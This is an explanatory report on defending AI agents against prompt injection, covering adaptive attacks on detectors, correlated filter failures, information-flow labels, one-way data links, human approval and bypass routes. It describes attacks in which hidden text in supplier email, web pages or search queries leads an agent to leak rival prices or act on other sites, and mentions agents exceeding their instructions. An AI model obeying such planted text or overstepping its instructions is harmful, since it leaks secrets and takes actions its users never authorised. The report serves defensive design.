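The results in the table come from attack texts that nobody had adapted to evade the detectors. A real attacker whose first email fails can reword it and try again.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt. It assumed that an attacker knows the defence and has plenty of computing power. The attacks came from automated search and an online competition of more than 500 people. The original papers for most of the defences reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

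Four of the 12 were detectors that screen text. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many of the texts that got through did not look harmful, and the researchers concluded that the detectors couldn't flag such texts without also blocking far more legitimate ones. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

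These tests favoured the attacker by giving the automated search the detector's score after each attempt, which a well-run guard would never reveal. But hiding the score helps less when an attacker can obtain the same detector, or rent the same model, and test attempts against it privately.

Newer models show the same pattern. Chen and colleagues let an automated attacker make up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks, starting with the original injection and revising it after each failure. They distinguished attacks that only change the agent's answer from attacks that make the agent change something else, such as a file or a message. The table shows four of the seven agents they tested.

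| Agent | Original injection | After revision | Revised, to change an answer | Revised, to change something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

All four models seemed nearly safe against the original injections, and GPT-5.5 seemed the safest. Against the revised injections, the models differed widely. The last column matters most for an agent that edits orders, and Sonnet 5 did far better there than the others. A 7.9% chance of a false order is still high if trying takes the attacker almost no effort.

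*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. Only output filtering, in which ordinary program code checks each reply before the user receives it, stopped all leaks, across 15,000 attacks. A program can search a reply for a secret it has been given, so the manufacturer could use such a filter to stop a rival's quoted price from leaving in an email. The filter wouldn't help with the minimum order of 500, because the program has no information showing that the clause is false.

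Some evaluations still use fixed attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (September 2026), a benchmark, draws its attacks from six set strategies and leaves out attackers who learn from the detector's responses. A buyer who sees a low miss rate in a product brochure needs to know whether the test included such attackers.

### Two filters that miss the same attacks

The American Raise the Bar principles require redundant filters to be independent, because a second filter adds little protection if it misses mostly the same attacks as the first. If two filters each miss 1% of attacks and the second misses 80% of what the first misses, 0.8% of attacks get past both, compared with 0.01% if their misses were independent.

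Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two filters that check the same input:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses. A ρ of 0 means that the misses are unrelated, and with equal miss rates a ρ of 1 means that the filters always fail together. If both filters miss 1%, the formula gives these results:

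| Correlation ρ | Both miss | Different attacks needed for a 63% chance that one gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | about 920 |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | about 330 |
| 0.8 | 0.80% | about 125 |
| 1 | 1% | 100 |

A correlation of only 0.1 makes joint misses eleven times as common as they would be with independent filters. Even with independent filters, the chance that at least one of 10,000 attacks gets through is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%, and software can send 10,000 emails cheaply. The table also assumes that each attack is a fresh random try, but an attacker who learns from failures needs fewer tries.

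Filters built on similar language models probably don't count as independent. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often such models miss the same cases. The study concerns checks on an agent's proposed actions, not on incoming text, but the checkers are the same kind of model. Yang had four language models and a set of 174 fixed rules judge 560 actions that they should have blocked. Two of the models missed 10.5% each. If their misses were unrelated, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. The fixed rules missed 13.4%. When Yang paired them with one of those two models, both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were unrelated.

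Choosing the second model from a different company added little. Some actions may be hard for every model to judge. Yang tried to separate the effect of difficult cases from that of similar design, but the estimated share due to difficulty ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

Fixed rules can miss harmful actions. They missed 53% of those in a field they did not cover, even though no attacker in the study was trying to avoid them. Yang notes that someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches.

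Alotaibi and Ahmed found a similar overlap among seven safeguards against jailbreaks, which are a user's attempts to make a model break its own rules. They attacked two older open models with each safeguard in place and recorded which harmful requests got through. For every pair of safeguards, the overlap in these requests was statistically indistinguishable from the overlap between two runs of the same attack on a model with no safeguard. Adding safeguards also increased false alarms. Based on each safeguard's separate false alarm rate, the full set was expected to refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but it refused 83%.

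Nasr and colleagues also combined several detectors, and their attacks still got through, so a second text filter would do little for the manufacturer's 30 pages of terms. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) proposes detection signals that work by different mechanisms. It observes that the defences that keep working tend to use properties an attacker can't easily change, such as where a text came from.

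A rule on the order tool meets that description. If the program refuses any order for more than twice the usual quantity until a clerk approves it, the false minimum can't cause such an order without that approval, however the supplier words the clause. Evidence that such rules withstand adaptive attackers is still thin. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against fixed rules. It cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they adapted to it by hand succeeded 2.6% of the time, but they used only one small model and one attack template.

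### The case for filtering anyway

Nasr and colleagues call detectors "useful—but limited". They are easy to install, and they stop opportunists, who probably send most of the hostile mail a company receives. They also make a determined attacker work harder and leave traces. David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine an attack, so a company that logs failed tool calls may notice it early. It is worth calling a supplier whose emails have triggered twelve alerts in a week, even if most alerts are false.

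Models themselves have become more resistant to prompt injection. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 did better than its rivals on a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company. But The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks still succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives later figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's testing. Attackers succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. In a general Gray Swan test, their success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The 2025 and 2026 tests may differ, but that probably doesn't fully explain the fall in success rate from a third after ten attempts to 2% after fifteen.

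In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, the success rate of prompt injection varied with the kind of attack. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions, succeeded about 0.05% of the time against the version called Sol. Attacks hidden in material the agent reads, such as a supplier's email, succeeded between 2.9% and 3.8% of the time against the three versions. The article cautions that these rates come from OpenAI's test environments and are not the chance of a real breach.

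A perfect score also doesn't rule out failure. If an attack really worked 2% of the time, 129 independent attempts would all fail in about one test out of 14. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

Developers' own results need outside checks, such as Gray Swan's public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that successful attacks rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas. Attacks were easier in the competition than they would be in practice, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August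 2026. New rounds give developers new attacks to test against, which a fixed benchmark can't do.

Better resistance means fewer attacks succeed, which may be enough for many tasks. A 2% failure rate under attack is tolerable for an agent that sorts newsletters, but not for one that can spend the company's money at will.

### Human readers and models with tools

Guards on classified networks can't check whether a document is true either. A false intelligence report in valid plain text will cross the boundary, and an analyst may believe it. Governments accept this risk, so holding filters for AI agents to a higher standard may seem unfair.

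A clerk and an agent differ mainly in what happens between reading and acting. A clerk who reads that every order must be at least 500 bearings recognizes this as the supplier's claim and can ask a colleague whether the company agreed to it. The clerk may still be fooled, as victims of invoice fraud are. An agent can turn the same mistake into an action within seconds. Syed and colleagues note that such an action may be hard to reverse and that the agent may repeat it before anyone notices. Here, the agent could apply the false minimum to every bearings order it places overnight.

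Attackers can also rent the same model the manufacturer uses and try hundreds of wordings before they send anything, which they can't do with a clerk. An attack that works may also work elsewhere. The competition's researchers found attack strategies that transferred across 21 of the 41 scenarios and several families of models. Chen and colleagues succeeded against all seven agents on 28% of their tasks, although they refined the attacks for each agent separately.

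The person supervising an agent may not see the mistake. The competition generally counted an attack only if the agent's final reply gave no sign of it, and participants still succeeded thousands of times. The manufacturer's clerk might read "three orders placed under the new terms" and have no reason to look further.

Narisetty and colleagues conclude that prompt injection in an agent with tools is a problem of authorisation rather than content. A government filter can let a doubtful document through because the analyst who reads it has limited authority and colleagues who review the work. An agent that reads prose nobody can verify needs similar limits.

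### Persuasion without a command

Text can also bias a decision without containing instructions. David C's example of prompt injection is a CV with a hidden instruction for a recruiter's model to approve the candidate. A candidate could instead fill the CV with phrases from the job advertisement, and the model might well give it a higher score. A filter that looks for instructions would find none, because every sentence describes the candidate.

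The manufacturer would have the same difficulty if it asked its agent to choose between two suppliers' proposals. Suppose one supplier writes three pages, all true, about failures in the type of steel its rival uses, and doesn't mention that its own bearings fail just as often. An accurate summary of both proposals would keep that emphasis, and the privileged model might choose that supplier. The proposal contains no injection, and a detector that flagged it would have to flag most sales writing.

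Chen and colleagues' revised attacks changed Sonnet 5's answers about five times as often as they made it take an unwanted action, which suggests that a model's answers are easier to change than its actions. Those attacks contained injected text, so ordinary persuasion may well work less often. Persuasion still matters when the answer is the decision, such as when an agent recommends a supplier. The manufacturer can have the program compare price, delivery time and failure rates in fixed fields. A buyer can read the prose and get the failure rates from someone other than the supplier.

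## One-way flow and controlled release

Filtering text requires judging its meaning, which nobody can do reliably for prose. A rule about the direction of data flow avoids this problem because it depends only on the data's source and destination. Defence networks and industrial plants rely on such rules.

### Bell–LaPadula and Biba

In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the American research organisation MITRE wrote a rule for keeping secrets in computers that serve people with different clearances. Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, soon produced the reverse rule for protecting integrity. Under both rules, every program and piece of data has a level.

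| Model | Protects | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell–LaPadula | Secrets | No reading up: a program cannot read data more secret than its own level | No writing down: it cannot write to a less secret level |
| Biba (strict form) | Integrity | No reading down: a program cannot read data less trustworthy than its own level | No writing up: it cannot write to a more trustworthy level |

Neither rule depends on a document's content. Bell–LaPadula bars a malicious program on a SECRET network from writing to the internet, so the program cannot mail any document there.

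The single-model purchasing agent needs both rules because it reads supplier mail and also holds rival suppliers' quotes. Bell–LaPadula alone would stop it from sending the quotes out, but a hidden paragraph in a supplier's email could still make it change a bank account, since that reveals no secret. Biba alone would keep supplier mail from influencing the bank records. But Biba lets data flow from trusted places to less trusted ones, so a program with access to the company's price list could mail the list to a supplier, perhaps just by picking the wrong recipient.

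The two rules need separate scales, one for secrecy and one for trustworthiness. A rival's quote is secret but untrusted, because an outsider wrote it. A published steel index is trustworthy, and anyone may read it. If the manufacturer ranked all its data on a single scale, it would have to misplace one of them.

Under both rules, the single model can do very little. It is not allowed to edit orders after reading the mail, or to answer suppliers after reading the quotes. Rules such as the "Rule of Two", which bars an unsupervised agent from combining outside input, private data and outward action, impose a similar restriction.

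### Data diodes in industrial plants

A data diode enforces one-way flow in hardware. In a common design, an optical fibre has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no change of settings can reverse the flow. A firewall can also restrict traffic to one direction, but an administrator can undo that by mistake.

Plants mostly use diodes to send data out. A plant records its temperatures, pressures and flow rates in a database called a historian, which office staff want for planning and billing. In the January 2026 guidance on operational technology, the NCSC and its partners recommend copying the historian through a one-way link to a second historian in a buffer network between the plant and the offices. Office systems query the copy, so their requests never enter the plant. One-way protocols and network rules may be enough for an ordinary site, but the agencies suggest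 considering hardware where the threat or risk is high.

If intruders get into the office network, the plant's owner can cut the other connections and keep the diode running, so engineers outside can still see what the plant is doing.

A diode guarantees only that data flows one way, so a diode pointing into the plant still lets in hostile files. Some designs put a diode in front of software that parses incoming files and makes them safe. The agencies do not accept this as a cross-domain solution, because a flaw in the parser would let the attacker in. They expect hardware to check the structure of the content before the software parses it.

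The agencies also warn against splitting a two-way protocol across two diodes, which they call an anti-pattern. Because many services need a request and an answer, an engineer might send requests through one diode and answers through the other, with software on the trusted side to match them up. Although each diode carries data in only one direction, the pair allows two-way communication. An attacker can then send a command in and read the result, and the only protection is the software that handles the hostile content.

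An agent builder can make the same mistake in software. Suppose the purchasing agent has one tool that can only fetch mail and another that can only send it. Each tool is one-way, but the model uses both, so a hidden instruction in a fetched email can lead it to send out the rival's prices.

### Sending plant data out to the AI

Nine agencies from seven countries applied the outbound pattern to AI in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The agencies encourage "push-based architectures", in which the plant sends data out to the AI system and the AI system has no persistent access to the plant's network. An attacker who takes control of the AI system therefore gains no standing connection to the controllers.

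According to the guidance, small predictive models tend to work close to the machinery, for example to spot early signs of a fault. Language models usually work in the business network, potentially on data exported from the plant. The agencies advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants.

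One of their examples, a fictional power generator, suits one-way flow well. An AI system studies sensor readings and maintenance records and tries to predict failures 30 days ahead. Staff decide when to do the repair, so a wrong prediction may lead to a premature replacement. The 30 days leave time for a person to carry the result back into the plant. One-way flow wouldn't suit a system that adjusts a valve every second, because it can't wait for a person to do that.

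Pushing data out protects the plant's integrity but weakens its confidentiality, the property Bell–LaPadula is meant to protect. Voltage or pressure readings can reveal what a company is making and when, and CISA and its partners note that a model trained on such readings may retain them for longer than the plant would. An attacker can also use a central store of plant data to plan a more precise attack. The agencies therefore tell owners to keep control of where the data goes and to avoid giving sensitive data to models hosted by outside companies.

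The person who carries the advice back can also be wrong. Operators may rely on the AI too much, or stop paying attention after too many false alarms. The agencies recommend training staff to compare the AI's output with other evidence, such as vibration sensor readings or what they can see and hear at the machine.

### Checks on data leaving a secret network

A secret network can't use an outbound diode so freely, because its data is what the owner wants to keep in. When an analyst needs to send a report to an ally, the export usually involves several checks:

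1. The author gives the report a sensitivity label, which states its classification and who may receive it.
2. The guard compares the label with the limit for the destination.
3. The guard searches the text for classification markings and sensitive words, and rebuilds the file without its metadata and earlier drafts.
4. A release officer, who has the authority to approve exports, reads the report and decides.
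5. The officer signs the approved file digitally, and the guard refuses any copy that somebody has changed since.

The label check depends on the author being honest and careful. If an analyst pastes a secret paragraph into an unmarked document, the label check will not detect it, though the word search or the officer may.

The officer decides whether this recipient should learn this fact now, which software can't do. The decision takes knowledge of the subject and the ally, and time to read. An office that releases ten reports a day has time for this, but an AI agent may send hundreds of messages a day. A model may have mixed text from a dozen sources in each message, leaving no author who knows which label applies. The software around the agent therefore has to keep track of the labels.

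### FIDES and labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that attaches two labels to everything an agent reads. The integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists the people who may read it.

When the agent combines two items, the result is untrusted if either item is. Only people on both lists may read it. If one document is for buyers and the bearings supplier, and another is for buyers and accounts staff, a text made from both is for buyers only:

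{buyers, bearings supplier} ∩ {buyers, accounts} = {buyers}

Strict Biba would stop a trusted program from reading supplier mail at all. FIDES allows the read but marks everything that follows from it. A model's reply takes on the labels of its whole context, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context shaped the reply. Ordinary software then checks two rules before a tool call:

- **Trusted action.** A consequential call goes ahead only if untrusted data has not influenced it.
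- **Permitted flow.** Data can go to a recipient only if that recipient is on the data's list of readers.

These rules resemble CaMeL's, and FIDES also stores outside text under variable names. But the privileged model in FIDES may open a variable when it needs the contents. The model's context then becomes untrusted, and the rules restrict what it can do next. The privileged model can also have a quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question about the variable. Each answer's label includes its type, so a policy can accept a yes or no where it would reject a sentence.

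Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark. After they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES with its rules off. With the rules on, none succeeded against either. The rules had a high cost when there was no attack:

| Tasks completed | Basic agent, no rules | Basic agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
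|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES beat the basic agent with rules by 8 percentage points on average, and by 16 points with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model. It still finished far fewer tasks than the agent with no rules.

The perfect security score depends on how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company has no list of the attacks it will face. If the manufacturer marks its order records as trusted and forgets that clerks paste suppliers' words into the remarks field, the rules will not block an injection there.

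Correct labels also don't guarantee a sensible decision. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change the account password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent could see amounts and dates, which counted as trusted, but the untrusted description of a payment was hidden in a variable. It judged a large payment suspicious without opening the description and changed the password, which the rules allowed.

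### Label creep

Labels only become more restrictive as data mixes. After enough mixing, nearly everything is labeled untrusted and hardly anyone may read it, a problem known as label creep. The basic agent dropped from 93.3% to 20.0% on the Slack tasks because one untrusted message restricts everything the agent does afterwards. The banking tasks that tell the agent to follow the instructions in a file fail for the same reason.

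The purchasing agent would soon run into this problem. Suppose it has read quotes from twelve suppliers in one context. Each quote may be read only by the buyers and the supplier who sent it, so only the buyers may read all twelve. The agent can then no longer answer any supplier, even to confirm a delivery date.

The program can delay label creep by starting a new context for each supplier. Christodorescu and colleagues note that wiping the context when a task changes is secure but can make the agent less useful, because the agent loses what it learned. Storing data in variables also helps. Costa and colleagues describe another approach from recent research, in which software works out which messages affected a reply and has the model rewrite the reply from those messages alone. The new reply then gets only the labels of those messages.

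Someone eventually has to relax a label. Security engineers call this declassification when it lets more people read the data, and endorsement when it marks untrusted data as trusted. Both are forms of release that reopen the route the label had closed, so an attacker who can't defeat the rules will try to obtain one.

Under one FIDES policy, an agent may send data to someone outside the list of readers if it chose to do so in a context free of untrusted data, on the reasoning that the user must have wanted it. This stops a paragraph hidden in untrusted data from starting a leak. It doesn't help if the user asks for the wrong thing or the model misunderstands the request, and it may not check what the message contains. Costa and colleagues note that a company can require both this rule and the reader list, which gives stronger protection but blocks more legitimate messages.

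### Human approval and its limits

Most agent products ask the user when the software can't decide. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, mostly from Microsoft, measured how many times an agent has to ask. They built their agent, Prudentia, on FIDES. Prudentia's privileged model can see the labels and the rules, so it can plan a route that avoids breaking the rules. The table gives results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, counting user approvals over all the tasks an agent completed.

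| Agent | Approvals | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals to FIDES's 36.8 and completed slightly fewer tasks overall, 73.2% against 75.7%.

Part of the reduction in approval requests comes from endorsement. If a harmless email lists ten tasks, an ordinary agent asks for approval ten times. Prudentia can ask the user to endorse the email once and then do all ten. But that endorsement covers every word of the email, including any hidden white-on-white text. To catch it, the user would have to read the whole email on an approval screen that shows the text as the model will read it.

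Kolluri and colleagues left blanket declassification of secrets out of Prudentia because whether private data may leave usually depends on the situation. The user instead approves each message that would send private data out, as a release officer does.

No attack succeeded against Prudentia on AgentDojo, but that result depends on the assumption that the user would stop every tool call that came from an injection. Evidence from a widely used product suggests that users often won't.

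Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, used to ask before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. A high rate alone proves little, because most commands are safe. The 2026 article also describes a better test, in which Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one approval request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

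Anthropic compared human approval with an automatic check that it sells as part of the product, and that check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so a mistake would not have affected them, and they may have been less careful than someone protecting their own files. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated. The study covered commands rather than outgoing messages, and a leaked price in an ordinary email is probably harder to notice than a command that deletes files.

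Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of single requests. Many of those rejections probably reflect preferences about the work rather than security concerns, but they show that people read a plan before answering. A company could therefore ask its staff fewer, larger questions. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that an approval request should show the data's source and labels, which an attacker can't change.

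An automatic reviewer doesn't get tired, but it makes mistakes too. Anthropic's uses a language model that sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the web pages and files the agent has read, so hostile text in them can't influence it directly. In tests, an early version missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes systems.

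### A reply that uses internal prices

The bearings supplier writes that steel has become more expensive and asks for £13.40 per bearing instead of £12.50. A hidden line asks the assistant to mention the lowest competing quote, so that the supplier can try to match it. The clerk tells the agent to reply with a counter-offer. The agent can reach four relevant items:

| Item | Who wrote it | Who may read it |
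|---|---|---|
| The supplier's email | Bearings supplier | Buyers, bearings supplier |
| A rival's quote of £12.10 | Rival supplier | Buyers, rival supplier |
| The most the company will pay, £13.00 | Purchasing manager | Buyers |
| The counter-offer, £12.80 | Purchasing manager | Buyers |

If a quarantined model reads all four and drafts the reply, only buyers may read the draft, so the permitted-flow rule blocks it. The rule would block even a good draft, because the label depends only on what the model read.

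Suppose the manufacturer loosens the policy to let a reply go out whenever the clerk asked for one. The clerk did ask, and the privileged model decided to send the reply without having read the supplier's email, so the call passes the trusted-action rule. The email the clerk wanted to send may then disclose the secret rival offer, for example by saying, "At £13.40 we would have to consider the £12.10 we have been offered elsewhere."

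The manufacturer could have the clerk review the draft first, but the sentence sounds like ordinary bargaining, and a clerk who has approved forty replies that morning may well approve this one too.

Releasing one number is safer than releasing a draft. The purchasing manager enters £12.80 as the offer to this supplier, and the program adds the supplier to that number's list of readers. The quarantined model then gets only the supplier's email and the £12.80. The buyers and the bearings supplier are on both lists, so the reply can go out under the permitted-flow rule with no further approval. The email still contains the hidden request for the lowest quote, but the model doesn't have that quote.

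This protects the prices, but the same hidden text could still make the model write "we accept £13.40", which contains no secret but might bind the company. The program can prevent that by putting the price, quantity and date into a standard sentence that the purchasing department has written, so that no model writes any part of the offer.

A smaller leak remains if the agent decides which prices to accept. Suppose the supplier knows that the company's limit is one of 32 prices, 10p apart, and asks whether particular prices would be acceptable. Even if the emails never contain the number £13.00, five truthful answers are enough to find the limit, because each one halves the possibilities. Like CaMeL, FIDES doesn't prevent leaks through the agent's behaviour. Costa and colleagues explain that preventing these leaks too would essentially mean forbidding the agent to write anything public after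 it may have read a secret. The manufacturer can instead limit how many price enquiries the agent answers and have the manager choose every counter-offer.

### Agent tasks that can run one way

A task can run in one direction if nobody needs an automatic answer from the other side. Whether that holds is sometimes less obvious than it looks:

| Task | Can it run one way? |
|---|---|
| Predict machine failures from exported plant data | Yes, outwards. Staff take the advice back to the plant |
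| Review security logs in an isolated network | Yes, inwards. Staff read the alerts on a screen there |
| Summarise supplier mail for a buyer | Yes, inwards, if the model has no tools and the summary cannot load anything from the internet |
| Search the web with company secrets in the context | No. The search terms go out |
| Research from web pages that another system has already downloaded | Yes, inwards |
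| Negotiate a price | No |

The NCSC and its partners recommend diodes for the second case, because an isolated monitoring network has to take in logs and network recordings, which are hard to inspect. Designers often overlook that a web search sends data out, because it seems like reading. A hidden instruction can tell the model to search for a phrase that contains the rival's quote, and whoever runs the site or the search service receives it.

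An agent with tools can also keep influence one-way when data has to move in both directions. If a user asks an agent to send a colleague the latest three emails, the agent needs the same two tool calls whatever the emails contain. It can send them without reading them, so a hostile email can't change what it does next. Kolluri and colleagues found that tasks of this kind on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites needed no approvals, and no attack on them succeeded.

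The share of such tasks varies with the type of work. Costa and colleagues judged that the next step depended on what the agent had read in 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, 10% of its travel tasks, and about 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks. Real office work may contain more of these tasks than the benchmark does.

Most of the manufacturer's purchasing work falls between the two. A new delivery date comes in as a checked number, and the program can confirm it by sending a standard sentence with the date filled in from the order system. The model that read the email then has no part in writing the reply.

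## Preventing routes around the boundary

Labels, filters and one-way links control only the data that passes through them. Suppose the purchasing agent saves its notes in a folder that another program copies to a website for suppliers. The rule on outgoing prices never runs, because the agent didn't send anything. Engineers therefore have to make sure that every flow goes through the check and that nobody can switch the check off.

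### Anderson's reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer, although any of them might write a program to get at the others' files. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out the recommendations of an expert panel. The panel proposed a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what its user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

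- It runs on every access.
- It resists tampering.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson adds that if a designer exempts some programs from the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism, so they must also resist tampering and be small enough to verify.

Anderson applied this to the Honeywell HIS 635 computer. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran without that limit. The operating system's 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were therefore part of the mechanism. Nobody could test that much code completely, and several teams that tried to break in had succeeded.

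Anderson thought a similar machine could be safe if users could only query a database. The query program would check every reference, and users could not run their own programs. The main remaining risk was that someone who built the system had hidden a way in.

An AI agent can be in either position. With four fixed tools, the purchasing agent resembles the query user, because a verifiable program handles each of its requests. If the manufacturer adds a command line so the agent can analyse spreadsheets, the agent resembles the Air Force's programmers, and checking the four tools no longer covers everything it can do.

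### How guards and plants close other routes

A guard must be impossible to bypass, and its builders achieve this mostly through its physical and software structure. In the control reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *SC-46 Cross Domain Policy Enforcement*, NIST tells organisations to avoid creating any logical path between the two network interfaces that could bypass the enforcement mechanism. For example, the guard's operating system must not be able to forward traffic from one network card to the other. Builders can go further and put the two sides on separate hardware.

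Inside the guard, the operating system can enforce the order of a linear pipeline by running each filter as a separate process with access only to its own input and output. An attacker who captures the PDF converter then still can't send anything directly to the order system. The Australian Cyber Security Centre asks for this kind of containment, so that the compromise of one component doesn't compromise the high side. It also warns of covert channels, which it defines as data paths the designers never intended.

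Plants have more equipment and more suppliers, so their version is looser. Sulwiński's *OT Network Segmentation* describes the method of SEQRED, an industrial security company. In this method, a buffer zone is the only point of contact between the office network and the plant, and a table lists which protocols may pass between each pair of zones and in which direction. Traffic from the offices to the controllers has to cross three other zones.

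The table lists the connections the engineers intended, but the plant may also contain undocumented ones. Sulwiński mentions a vendor's temporary remote access that nobody removes. He recommends taking an inventory of all connections before the design starts and afterwards using tools that monitor the network and report traffic the table doesn't allow.

### The Polish energy attacks of December 2025

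On 29 December 2025, attackers sabotaged equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms in Poland. Sulwiński lists the attack among incidents in which missing segmentation helped the attackers. However, the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, one of the country's national incident response teams, found that the sites often had separate subnets. One device at each site both enforced the separation and provided remote access for maintenance. Its remote login was exposed to the internet and didn't require multi-factor authentication.

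Administrator rights on this device let the attackers get past the separation between subnets. CERT Polska thinks they used those rights to obtain an account with access to every subnet, and notes that they could also have gained that access by changing the settings. They damaged the controllers that link the sites to the grid operators. The operators lost remote control of the sites, but electricity generation continued. In Anderson's terms, the device checked the traffic between subnets but didn't resist tampering.

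The same morning, attackers stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system at a plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. Staff restarted them before any customer lost heat or power, and at first assumed that maintenance contractors had made a mistake. It took investigators more than three months to analyse the incident. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) reconstructs the route:

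1. The attackers took control of the firewall at a wind farm.
2. From there they reached a cellular router, which connected the farm to the grid operator over a private mobile network.
3. The private network let any device on it contact any other, so they searched it and found a controller at the heat plant.
4. The controller's administrator account still had its factory password.
5. The controller was also on the plant's internal network, and through it the attackers reached the machinery.

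The grid operator required all communication over its link to the wind farm's control equipment to use a serial protocol, which makes it harder for an intruder at a farm to get into the operator's network. The farm complied, but no rule covered the router's administration interface, which the farm had connected to its ordinary network.

Once inside the heat plant, the attackers tried to log in to its firewall and failed, then failed again three days later. The failures didn't stop them because they had come in by a route that avoided the firewall. An inventory that listed the mobile link as "plant to grid operator" would have given its purpose but not everything that could use it.

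CERT Polska found that the same configuration is common among Polish users of private mobile networks and believes it is widespread abroad. It advises these users to block unneeded connections between devices on the network. A plant that can't verify the security of such a network should trust it no more than it trusts the internet.

### Conduits that an agent design can overlook

An agent's designers can make the same mistake, because the agent's parts often share services that nobody thinks of as connections. Each route below could bypass the boundaries in the purchasing agent's zone map.

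| Conduit | How it could arise | How to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared memory | The quarantined model saves a supplier's words, and the privileged model loads them a week later | Separate memories, with no common search |
| Common file store | An attachment lands in the folder where the privileged model looks for company policy | Folders that only one zone can write to |
| Browser session | The agent opens a supplier's page in a browser that is still logged in to the bank | A new browser profile without logins |
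| Code interpreter with network access | A script that compares quotes can also send them out | No network access, or only to listed addresses |
| Connectors that users add | A buyer links a calendar, and outsiders' invitations enter the privileged model's context | Block new connectors until someone assigns them to a zone |
| Messages between agents | The purchasing agent asks an accounts agent to change a bank record | Apply the rules for the original sender's data to the message |

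An ordinary browser stops the code on one website from reading data on another. An agent with the user's logins isn't subject to that rule, because it acts as the user on every site. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) describes an attack that the browser company Brave demonstrated on Perplexity's AI browser Comet. The user asked only for a summary of a page, but hidden text on the page made the assistant act on other sites, for example by fetching a one-time password from the user's email. Vardanyan, whose company makes a browser agent, recommends giving agents specialised tools with limits written in code instead of a general ability to browse.

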